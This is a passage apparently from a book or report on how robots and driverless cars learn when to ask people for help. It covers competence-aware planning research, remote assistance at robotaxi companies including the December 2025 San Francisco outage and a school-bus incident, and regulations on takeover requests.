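At first, the robot asked for approval for almost half its actions. By run 25 it was trying out supervision, and by run 100 it had stopped using both of these middle levels. The share of actions done by a person was the same at the end as at the start, but the number may have fallen if the runs became shorter. For example, the percentages would fit a person doing three of 24 actions in a run at the start and one of eight in a run at the end.

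The car in the blocked lane eventually passed the obstacle without human involvement. Fewer than 60 signals would be very weak evidence for allowing this on a real road. Even 60 favourable responses to exactly the same manoeuvre would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 5%. The researchers did add one safeguard so that approval to edge out when an oncoming car was far away did not lead the system to predict approval at any other distance.

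The journal version tested a car on a simplified map of Amherst, Massachusetts, with four simulated supervisors. Three gave the correct response at least 80%, at least 90% and 100% of the time. The fourth began at 60% and improved by 10 percentage points after each trip. With all four, the system learned the best level of autonomy for every state it could reach, although the 80% supervisor had to give roughly twice as many signals as the one who improved. The car also changed its routes to avoid the busy town centre and the university. This resembles the competence-aware path planning described earlier, except that the car avoided places where it expected to need a person's help, rather than places where it expected its perception to fail.

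These simulations tested a simpler problem than the four levels suggest, because the best level in every situation was either human control or no human involvement, according to the journal version's appendix. Prior approval and supervision were useful only as intermediate steps towards those levels, so the results do not show that the system can recognise when permanent supervision is best.

### What the convergence theorem promises

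Basich and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a competence-aware system will eventually use the cheapest level in every state. Besides gated exploration, the theorem requires that:

- the person responds to each situation with fixed probabilities, and the robot's estimates approach them as it collects more responses
- the robot keeps meeting every combination of state and action
- the robot can reach the best level by moving between neighbouring levels, all of which the person would allow.

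The proof has two steps. First, as the robot collects more responses, its estimated probabilities get so close to the true ones that another response has almost no chance of changing its choice of level. Second, exploration always leaves some chance of moving to a neighbouring level, so the robot will eventually get permission to use the best one.

The last condition can fail if a supervisor would let the robot open doors alone but refuses to watch it do so. The robot starts out needing approval before it acts, and it must work under supervision before it can act alone, so it will keep asking for approval indefinitely.

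The theorem also sets no limit on how long learning takes. If a car met a rolling road block once every two years and needed 30 responses to learn what to do, it would take 60 years. The model can shorten this by applying what it learned in similar situations, but the blocked-lane experiment restricted such generalisation because a wrong guess could cause a crash.

The probabilities of people's responses also change as they get to know a robot. Basich and colleagues expect early mistakes to matter less over time, provided that the robot's abilities stay the same. A software update could change those abilities and make the old responses misleading. The researchers suggest training supervisors before the robot starts work and giving them standard criteria for their responses.

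### When the supervisor is wrong

The theorem says that the system will reach its "competence", but the word has a special meaning here. In the formal model, the competence for action a in state s is

the level l with the lowest expected total cost, given the person's true response probabilities.

It describes the robot and its supervisor together. The 2020 paper acknowledges that the system can only be as competent as its supervisor believes it to be.

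An overcautious supervisor can lead the robot to make many needless requests, even when the system has correctly learned how that person behaves. Suppose the robot could open the door safely every time, but the supervisor overrides 60% of its attempts and approves 60% of its requests. With the earlier costs, the best permitted level is prior approval, at a cost of 5.8, although the robot could open the door alone at a cost of 1.

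An overtrusting supervisor is more dangerous. Suppose the robot damages one door in five, at a cost of 50 each time, but its domain model puts the chance of damage at zero. The supervisor doesn't notice the damage, never overrides an attempt, and agrees to let the robot work alone. The planner then calculates the cost of acting alone as 1, but the real average is 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11, which is more than the 8 that human control would cost. More experience won't correct this, because the system updates its predictions of the person's behaviour but not its domain model. The method assumes that the domain model is accurate wherever the robot may act by itself.

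A supervisor's silence is a weak signal because one who watches closely and sees nothing wrong is as silent as one who is looking at a phone. Comparing the robot's predictions with its actual success rate, as the Brier score does, could reveal the difference.

Basich and colleagues see an advantage in relying on the person, because a robot can respect a limit without understanding the reason for it. Someone who knows about black ice on a pavement can hold back a robot whose sensors can't detect it. The definition also avoids an arbitrary threshold for competence, such as a 95% success rate. These are good reasons to rely on a person who knows more than the robot. Relying on people would have helped little with the crust that trapped Spirit, because its operators also thought the ground was firm.

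### Finding out what the supervisor noticed

Even a careful supervisor can seem erratic to a robot whose model leaves out an important detail. Suppose a robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and its model includes only whether a door is open or closed. If the supervisor overrides every attempt at a pull door and no others, the overrides will seem random to the robot.

In the door example, the 30% chance of an override might have arisen this way if 30% of the doors were pull doors and 70% were push doors. Supervising every attempt costs 4.7 on average. A robot that could tell the doors apart would leave pull doors to the person at a cost of 8 and open push doors under supervision at a cost of 2, for an average of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8. If it were allowed to open push doors without supervision, the average would fall to 3.1.

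Data from a prototype self-driving car suggest that a model trained on one driver could mislead the car about another. The 2020 paper mentions integrating the system with a prototype but reports only simulation results. The journal version analyses how two safety drivers supervising the prototype overrode it by braking or accelerating, and compares three kinds of override with 11 features in the car's model. One feature had a correlation of −0.15 with one kind of override for the first driver and 0.26 for the second.

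The paper reports that no correlation was stronger than 0.4 in either direction, but its table lists −0.41 and −0.55 for the second driver. The general point still holds, since even −0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation. Two drivers are enough to show that people differ, but not how much they usually differ. The analysis looked only at why drivers stepped in, so it doesn't show whether the learning system improved the car's driving.

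Drivers may also step in for reasons unrelated to safety. If the car is waiting sensibly behind a parked lorry and other vehicles are queuing behind it, the driver may feel pressure to take over. The car's model may omit the queue because it doesn't affect whether the manoeuvre would succeed.

In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), Basich, Svegliato and colleagues proposed a way to find such missing features. The software looks for a situation it has met often but where it still can't predict the person's response. It then searches the sensor data its planner hasn't been using for a feature that would explain why the responses differ. Suppose a robot has received equal numbers of approvals and refusals at closed doors. If it adds door weight to its model, it may discover that the person approves every light door and refuses every heavy one.

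The software trains a new prediction model on three-quarters of the recorded responses and tests it on the rest. It keeps the feature only if predictions improve by a set amount. It does not add every available feature from the start because each one multiplies the number of states the planner must consider. Ten extra yes-or-no features would multiply that number by 1,024.

In *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2021) tested a later version on 200 simulated campus deliveries. They included false clues, such as a building in which door colour always matched door size. The improved system found all four features it needed: the size of a door, how it opened, the visibility at a crossing and the time of day. By the end, it used the best level of autonomy in nearly all states and asked for help less often, while the standard system kept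 needing help at a constant rate.

Both systems began with the best level in about 93% of states, because most places on the campus had no obstacle. The remaining states were the risky ones, so a robot could score 93% while using the wrong level at nearly every door and crossing. The 2020 version shows a clearer difference on a single repeated delivery, where the standard system used the best level in fewer than 40% of the states it had visited, over 40 percentage points below the improved system. In that test, however, the improved system did not learn that visibility matters, because the route had only one crossing and there was no other to compare it with.

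The 2021 paper also describes a test of a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot3, in a space with push and pull doors. The robot first took the shortest route and needed a person to open a pull door. After adding door type to its model, it went through a push door, then tried another pull door, and the person refused. It had not yet learned whether the person objected to all pull doors or only to the first one. On its third route it used only push doors, although that route was longer.

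The method can find only what the sensors record. In the simulation, the supervisor cared about pedestrian traffic, but the robot could not measure it directly, so the method added time of day to the list instead. This substitute works as long as the pavements are busy at the usual hours. On the day of a football match, the robot could wrongly predict that a crowded crossing will be quiet.

### Several helpers with different skills

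The original model has one supervisor, who can always rescue the robot. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) extends it to a group of remote operators, some of whom may be busy, tired, less skilled or on a bad connection. The planner includes each operator's condition in the robot's state and predicts how that condition will change.

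In one example, a robot chooses between a destination worth 100 points, which lies beyond some ice, and an easier one worth 10. An expert can steer the robot over the ice, but an apprentice would probably let it slide into the water. Each is on duty half the time. The original system can't tell the two apart, so it learns that help on the ice works about half the time and always chooses the easier destination. The extended system crosses the ice when the expert is available and otherwise chooses the easier destination, for an average of 55 points before deductions.

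The researchers tested both systems on a simulated drone that had to photograph four places. Operators could take the pictures for it, usually with better results, but this kept them from helping other drones.

| System | Value of the photographs | Cost of human help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 260.0 | 143.7 | 116.0 |
| Extended | 212.6 | 24.4 | 188.2 |

The extended system had a much better total but less valuable photographs. Its advantage came entirely from using less of the operators' time, so the result depends on how heavily the researchers penalized that use. If both systems' behavior stayed the same and the penalty were less than about 40% as large, the original would have the better total. In a separate learning test, the extended system found the best level in every state, while the original found it in only 78%.

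In a second simulation, delivery vehicles shared a local operator, who could be busy, and a distant one with an unreliable connection. The extended system had the lowest average cost on all eight routes and asked for help about half as often as the original. In both tests, the planner always had accurate information about each operator's condition. Companies that support driverless cars remotely can easily tell whether an operator is busy or the connection is slow, but they would find it harder to measure how tired an operator is.

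The original model also assumes that the robot knows its own state. Connor Basich's doctoral thesis, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), extends the model to robots that are uncertain about their state. This would matter for a rover whose visual odometry has failed, because it can't look up the right level of autonomy for a place without knowing where it is.

The thesis also deals with people who react to what they expect the robot to do next. Suppose a car is waiting behind a lorry and the driver brakes because the car seems about to pull out. The original model would record an override of "wait" and learn that the driver disliked waiting, when the driver actually wanted it to wait longer.

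### Changing behaviour instead of asking

All these systems need a person who can respond in time, which a rover on Mars rarely has. Justin Svegliato, Basich, Sandhya Saisubramanian and Zilberstein proposed an alternative in *Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2022). Metareasoning means reasoning about the robot's own decision-making. In their system, one process works on the main task while separate safety processes each monitor a particular danger and recommend adjustments, such as a lower speed. Another program resolves conflicts between the recommendations and is designed to keep the danger low while interfering as little as possible with the task.

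Suppose a rover is crossing rough ground as a dust storm approaches. The process that monitors the ground rates full speed as dangerous, and half speed or stopping as safe. The process that monitors dust rates either speed as safe but stopping as dangerous, because the rover would still be in the open when the storm arrived. Half speed is the only option that both processes rate as safe, so the rover slows down and continues without waiting a day for instructions.

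The researchers tested the approach on a simulated rover and found it effective. Engineers can add a safety process for a new danger without rewriting the main plan, but each process covers only a danger that somebody anticipated. There are also some problems that nothing the robot can do will solve. For example, if a robot can't open pull doors, approaching one more slowly won't help.

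## How driverless cars get help from remote workers

Driverless taxi companies keep people on duty to answer their cars within seconds, whereas a Mars rover may wait a day for an answer. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how this works. Aurora (2026) and the other six replied in February and March. Their replies give an unusually detailed account, but outsiders have checked little of what the companies wrote.

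### One request from start to finish

Suppose a driverless taxi comes to a street where a lorry is unloading and cones close part of the lane. Waymo's software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if the car could confidently go on alone. The system finds a free worker whom Waymo has certified for that kind of question. Workers wait in a common pool and take requests from any car, so nobody is watching the car before it sends a request.

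Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, says its workers can see the car's planned actions and can see and hear what its sensors pick up. Cars from Motional, another developer, stop and send a description of the situation with a proposed plan. Motional's workers can use the outside cameras and sensors but can't see or hear the passengers.

Some questions that remote workers answer have nothing to do with driving, such as whether the cabin is clean. When a street is blocked, a Waymo worker can point out that a lane is closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path, according to a Waymo list quoted by the technology site Gizmodo. A Motional worker can approve the car's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area.

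The car then checks the answer against its surroundings. In one example from Waymo's letter, a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into its path. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the worker proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits. If the lorry drives off, the car no longer needs an answer. Waymo says its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before anyone replies.

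Network delays are a small part of the time a driverless car waits for a remote worker's answer. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 3.4 metres during the 250-millisecond delay to Waymo's centres abroad and 67 metres while a worker looks at the scene for five seconds. The car therefore has to check the answer against the current scene, wherever the worker is.

### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates, while in remote assistance the car's software does all three. The table combines information from the companies' letters with figures they later gave to Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, which appear in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

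| Company | Can a worker move the car directly? | One-way network delay, in milliseconds | Where the workers are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140, at worst 500 | Michigan |
| Motional | No | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Nevada |
| Nuro | No | 200 | United States |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | Texas, California |
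| Waymo | Only a short nudge at 2 mph | 150 or 250 | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
| Zoox | No | At worst 333 | United States |

Tesla lets remote workers drive a car only after they have tried everything else. They can take control only if the car is stationary or moving at 2 mph or less, and the car's system must grant access. Tesla allows this so that workers can quickly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a field crew or the emergency services.

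Waymo's tool is much more limited. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained worker can prompt it to creep forward a short distance at a fixed steering angle to get out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

Delay matters much more when a remote worker is driving the car than when they are giving it advice. Suppose the signal takes 0.3 seconds each way and a pedestrian steps out in front of the car. Even if the worker reacts instantly, the car will travel for 0.6 seconds before it starts to brake. That is 2.7 metres at 10 mph and 8 metres at 30 mph, which is a good reason to limit remote driving to low speeds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research that sets a similar limit for advice.

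### How often the cars ask

Markey asked how many requests the cars make per mile or per trip, and how often the answers change what the cars do. All seven companies withheld the figures. Waymo called them trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also argued that the number means little, since the car resolves most requests itself. May Mobility said its rate was changing quickly and that companies measure it differently, so a comparison could mislead. Nuro cited security and privacy as well as commercial secrets.

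Markey's office argues that a car which often needs human guidance is less autonomous than its maker claims, and that the public should know. This is a fair argument for publishing the rate, but the rate alone would be a poor measure of competence. Suppose two fleets each drive 1,000 miles and meet ten situations that they can't handle alone:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 100 | 5 |
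| Requests the car really needed to make | 10 | 5 |
| Missed failures | 0 | 5 |

Fleet B asks far less often, but only because it goes ahead in half of the situations where it should ask. A company could lower its request rate by changing the threshold for asking, without improving the car. The rate also depends on the roads and on whether the company counts requests that the car resolved itself.

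Motional did publish one trend: unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. The percentages alone don't prove that its cars ask for help less often. If the cars ask about everything else as often as before, total requests have fallen by almost 90%. But the share would also fall to 6% if requests about obstacles stayed the same and all the others became about 140 times as common. The first explanation is much more likely, since Motional has improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles.

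A more useful disclosure would include the number of requests per mile, how often the answer changed the car's plan, and how often a car failed without asking. May Mobility objects that companies count differently, which is a reason to agree on definitions. Regulators could supply them. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses driverless taxi services, has already defined a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help.

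In November 2023 Cruise, General Motors' now-closed driverless taxi company, told CNBC that its cars asked for help about every four to five miles and were in remote sessions for 2 to 4% of their driving time. Cruise argued that the cars often asked for help before it was certain that they needed it. These figures describe technology that is now several years old.

### How many cars one worker can support

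In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per worker. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the workers as overseeing the cars, but Waymo says they answer requests and do no monitoring. The actual ratio at busy moments is uncertain because some cars are parked and each worker is certified for only some tasks.

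These figures imply an upper limit on the time workers spend helping Waymo's cars. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars make about 400,000 paid trips in that time. Even if the workers never paused between requests, they could spend an average of only about 1.8 minutes on each trip. The number of requests could still be high if each took a few seconds.

Researchers began working on such ratios long before driverless taxis. In the early 2000s Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and their colleagues at Brigham Young University proposed a simple estimate, which they called fan-out:

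fan-out = (time a robot can work alone / time a person spends on each interaction) + 1.

If a car drives for 20 minutes between requests for help and a worker takes 30 seconds to handle each one, one worker can support 20/0.5 + 1 = 41 cars. The formula assumes each request arrives just as the worker finishes the previous one, so the worker is always busy and no car ever waits.

In 2008 Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting time to this kind of estimate for people who supervise several drones. A drone may wait while the operator deals with another one, works out what is going on, or fails to notice that it needs attention. Including these delays cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. If each request in the example involved another 30 seconds of waiting, fan-out would fall from 41 cars to 21.

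A driverless car that explicitly asks for help doesn't rely on a remote worker to notice the problem. But the worker still has to understand an unfamiliar street within seconds, and other cars may already be waiting. Cruise told CNBC that it had one worker for every 15 to 20 cars. If each car needed help 3% of the time, a worker who was always busy could support 33 cars, so Cruise's workers would have been free about half the time. That spare time keeps waits short on an ordinary day.

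### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights there. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark signals as an all-way stop, where every driver must stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car requested confirmation from a remote worker before crossing, and waited at the junction for the answer.

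According to Waymo's filing to the CPUC (Waymo, 2026), its cars began to meet unlit traffic lights around noon, without serious trouble at first. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote help rose far above normal, and workers took longer to answer. Some cars stood at unlit traffic lights until a worker replied, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told the cars to park or return to their depots.

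Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That is an average of about two stops per car, though several accounts of the outage misreported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the remaining cases people had to retrieve the car.

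Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account largely supports him, although the cars were designed to wait for confirmation. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet.

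### Why the requests piled up

A simple queueing model shows how a team of remote workers that is large enough on ordinary days can be far too small during an outage. Suppose 300 cars share five workers, each car asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The cars then send 5 requests a minute, and the workers can answer 10. If the requests are independent, standard queueing formulas predict that about one in eight will have to wait, for an average of 12 seconds.

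Now the traffic lights fail, and each car asks for help after every 10 minutes of driving. With no delays, the cars would send 30 requests a minute, three times as many as the workers can answer. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest send only 10 requests a minute. At that point 100 cars are driving and 200 are stopped, each waiting about 20 minutes for an answer.

| Response to the outage | Cars waiting at any moment | Average wait |
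|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 minutes |
| Twice as many workers | 100 | 5 minutes |
| Half the cars leave the area | 50 | 5 minutes |
| Cars drive for 40 minutes between requests | About 1 | About 11 seconds |

The last response works best because it removes the shared cause of the requests for help. Cars that know about the outage don't need a person to confirm at each junction that the lights are off. Doubling the staff helps much less and is hard to do at short notice.

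Companies can normally employ fewer remote workers by pooling them across cities, because cities are often busy at different times. Pooling probably didn't help enough in December because the 829 cars equalled more than a quarter of the fleet Waymo reported two months later. Andrew Daw, Robert Hampshire and Jamol Pender have studied this staffing problem mathematically, using remote support for driverless cars as one example. When the number of independent requests doubles, a company needs less than twice as many workers to keep waits short. But they found no such saving when requests arrive in batches and the batches get larger.

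Such a backlog greatly raises H, the penalty for asking in the ask-or-act rule, since a 20-minute wait is 240 times as long as a five-second one. A car that knew the length of the queue could ask only when the answer was worth the wait. Going ahead without asking would still carry some risk, because police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions that evening, and the rule for dark signals doesn't cover an officer's gestures.

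### The work left to police and fire crews

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which ended new trips but did not clear the streets of cars that had already stopped.

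Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire. In seven incidents, Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

A Waymo also blocked firefighters well before the surge in requests created a backlog. They arrived at about 2:20 p.m. at the electrical substation that had caused the outage and had to spend time moving the car out of the way. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie recalls phoning Waymo's chief executive to ask that the cars leave the streets.

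Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency crews had to move its cars themselves, while the city has records of at least four and believes that many more went unrecorded. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved another 62 cars (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). Even the lower count supports the complaint of Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, that her colleagues had become "default roadside assistance". This work fell to the city rather than Waymo, so a company that counted only its own losses would employ too few people to answer the phone.

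An earlier warning came in June 2025, when dispatchers handling an emergency called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

Waymo has since changed several things:

- An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.
- Staff can mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests.
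- According to the SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo has trained its hotline staff further and now sorts operational problems by urgency.

The second change matches the best response in the queue example, but it covers only power failures. An earthquake, a mobile network failure or a sudden evacuation could make every car send a different kind of request at once. An alert that responded to any sudden cluster of similar requests would be more useful than one for dark traffic signals alone. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives would not say how many extra staff the company had for a surge, or commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" messages directly into the cars' software.

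### The wrong answer about a school bus

Remote workers answered too slowly in San Francisco, while one in Austin, Texas, gave a car the wrong answer. The Waymo passed a school bus that was picking up students on the morning of 12 January 2026, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) adds that the bus's red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out, so Texas law required the car to remain stopped.

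The law firm Reyes Law gives the most specific account of the exchange, based on the NTSB's preliminary findings. The car stopped for the bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

Markey's office treats this as evidence against all seven companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The criticism is partly right. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. But this car had asked about the fact that made passing the bus dangerous. If no child was in its way, a check for collisions would have found nothing wrong with the path.

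The car could still have combined the worker's answer with its own evidence. Suppose its cameras make it 95% sure that the signals are on, and workers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. If the worker says they are off, the chance that they are on is

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 28%.

That is far too high a risk to take near children when the alternative is to wait a minute. If a second worker independently gave the same answer, the risk would fall to about 0.8%. But two workers looking at the same unclear picture might make the same mistake, so a second answer would reduce the risk by less than this. Waymo has not published how its software weighs a worker's answer against what the cameras show.

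The error also shows that advice can be hard to separate from remote driving. The worker never touched the controls, but their one-word answer decided whether the car would break the law. Markey's office asked whether the worker held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an old image. About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines and need only a local licence, although Waymo says it trains them in American road rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to a team in the United States. We can't tell whether requiring a US licence would have prevented the mistake unless we know where this worker was.

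Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to update their software, after its cars illegally passed stopped buses in Austin at least 19 times. Waymo said that none of these incidents involved a collision and that its cars safely met thousands of school buses a week. Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem.

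Waymo's letter to Markey, written five weeks after the January error, does not mention any change made in response to the error. It does describe a general rule that a worker who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain before answering live requests again. This may stop that worker from repeating the error, but the car could still accept the same wrong answer from someone else. Markey had also asked for details of every crash or near miss to which remote assistance contributed. Waymo withheld these as confidential, and the NTSB made the school bus case public two weeks later. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that another Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March.

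### Rules for remote help

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States. In March 2026 Markey asked the road safety regulator NHTSA to investigate, and said he was working on a bill to set strict limits on the use of remote workers.

California has gone further on emergencies. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, requires companies to have a phone line by 1 July 2026 on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. This addresses the 53-minute call, but a company can answer promptly and still take a long time to move the car.

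When Waymo asked the CPUC for permission to expand its service, San Diego's public transport agency objected, pointing to the December outage and the risk that stopped cars would block its trams and buses. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions, then approved the expansion on 14 August. They ruled that the agency's objections were outside the scope of that decision because the DMV is responsible for road safety and a separate CPUC rulemaking covers wider policy.

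In that rulemaking, San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, joint exercises with city agencies, and access to data on where cars stop and for how long. The exercises could be the most useful part, because a company can test its staffing in a simulated outage before a real one happens.

Other countries regulate the helpers more directly. A 2021 German law requires a fully driverless car to have a technical supervisor, who can approve a manoeuvre the car proposes or switch off its automated driving. Germany has had separate rules for remote driving since December 2025. In 2023 China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines that require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis.

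At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people on duty, about 14 times as many as Waymo had. A fixed ratio is easy to enforce, but it doesn't account for how often the cars request help. In the queue example, one worker for every 60 cars is enough on a normal day, and even the outage would require only somewhat more than one for every 20. A limit on how long a stopped car may wait for help would more directly address what matters to the people stuck behind it. The company could then choose between hiring more workers and building cars that request help less often.

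## Takeover requests and safe stops when no help arrives

Remote help depends on a working connection and an available worker. A level 3 car relies instead on the person in the driving seat, who may be watching a film. The car must issue a takeover request before it leaves its operational design domain, and stop by itself if that person doesn't respond.

### How a car checks its limits

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. A driver can switch the system on only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The driver must also be belted in and available, the weather must be suitable, and the system must have detected no faults in itself. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the car must normally issue a takeover request at once.

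A car can measure or look up some conditions, but it has to infer others from indirect signs:

| Condition | How the car can check it | How the check can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Measures it at the wheels | Rarely wrong by much |
| Road type | Looks up its position on a stored map | The map is out of date, or the position is wrong |
| Rain | Measures water on the windscreen or road | The rain is much heavier a kilometre ahead |
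| Visibility | Infers it from how far away it still detects objects | An empty road offers nothing to detect |
| Grip | Infers it from moisture, temperature and wheel slip | The wheels reach the ice before the car notices it |
| Driver's readiness | Infers it from blinking, head movements and use of the controls | The driver is awake but not paying attention |

In a working draft on automated urban shuttles, the European Commission (2021) expressed several weather limits as quantities, such as the minimum visibility in fog and the maximum rainfall. Software can easily compare a reading with these limits, but a decision about the road ahead would then be based on the weather around the car.

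A car nearing one of its operating limits can sometimes stay within it by slowing down. Regulation No. 157 requires sensors that reliably detect objects 150 metres ahead for a top speed of 130 km/h, 75 metres for 90 km/h and 46 metres for 60 km/h. If fog cuts the sensors' range from 150 to 75 metres, the car should therefore slow to about 90 km/h. Slowing down doesn't solve some problems, such as the motorway ending.

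Digital Trends' *Mercedes Drive Pilot Test Drive* reports that the first version of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, an early level 3 system, worked only on certain divided highways, by day and in clear weather, at up to 37 mph (60 km/h). It asked the driver to take over whenever it detected an emergency vehicle, because it couldn't tell an ambulance that needed to pass from a police car pulling it over. A later version added road-moisture sensors and microphones to detect sirens, and it could move aside for an emergency vehicle by itself. But according to T3's *This level 3 autonomous driving system can do 59 mph*, it still needed a car ahead to follow.

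### From the request to a standstill

Regulation No. 157 distinguishes between events the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, and unplanned ones, such as roadworks or a load that has fallen off a lorry. For a planned event, the car must ask early enough to stop before it gets there if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem. The request then follows a fixed sequence:

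| Time | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, adds a sound or vibration, and turns off films and games on its own screens |
| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning stronger and includes a vibration or jolt, unless it is stationary |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins to stop, with its hazard lights on and a more urgent signal to the driver |
| After stopping | Switches the system off and stays still until a person moves the car |

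The car should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared during this manoeuvre. It must aim to stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. Only a system that can change lanes during the manoeuvre may drive faster than 60 km/h. After a severe fault, the car may begin to stop without waiting 10 seconds.

At motorway speed, those 10 seconds cover a long distance:

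| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Further distance to stop at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total | About 200 m | About 525 m |
| Detection range the regulation requires | 46 m | 150 m |

A car at 130 km/h reaches an obstacle 150 metres away in about 4 seconds. If its sensors have only just detected the obstacle, the car can't give the driver 10 seconds to respond, so it has to brake on its own. The regulation therefore requires the system to keep driving throughout the takeover request and to be able to stop for a blocked lane.

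The 10 seconds are useful only if the car can predict its loss of competence from a map, a report of a closure or a trend in its own readings. Suppose a car needs 150 metres of visibility, and visibility is falling by 5 metres every second. At 130 km/h, the car needs 10 seconds for the request and another 9 to stop. Visibility will fall by 95 metres in that time, so the car should ask when it can still see about 245 metres, unless it can slow down enough to carry on safely. Some of these early requests will be needless, because the fog may thin before visibility drops to 150 metres.

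The driver can also become unavailable without any change in the road. The car must detect at least two signs of an available driver, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it gives a warning and must issue a takeover request within another 15 seconds. Someone who fell asleep just after showing both signs could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or almost 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car began to stop.

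### How quickly people take over

Most experiments measure how long people take to touch the wheel or a pedal after a takeover request. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. People took longer if they had been using a handheld device, and less time if the situation was urgent.

Some drivers can respond too late even when the average response time is well below 10 seconds. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people take over from an automated car on a simulated motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h), with no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. The slowest responses took 25.8 and 21.0 seconds, respectively, by which time a car that followed Regulation No. 157 could already have stopped.

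Drivers can respond quickly to a takeover request but still drive poorly. In a 2013 driving simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues compared warnings of 5 and 7 seconds. With the shorter warning, people decided what to do sooner but generally drove worse.

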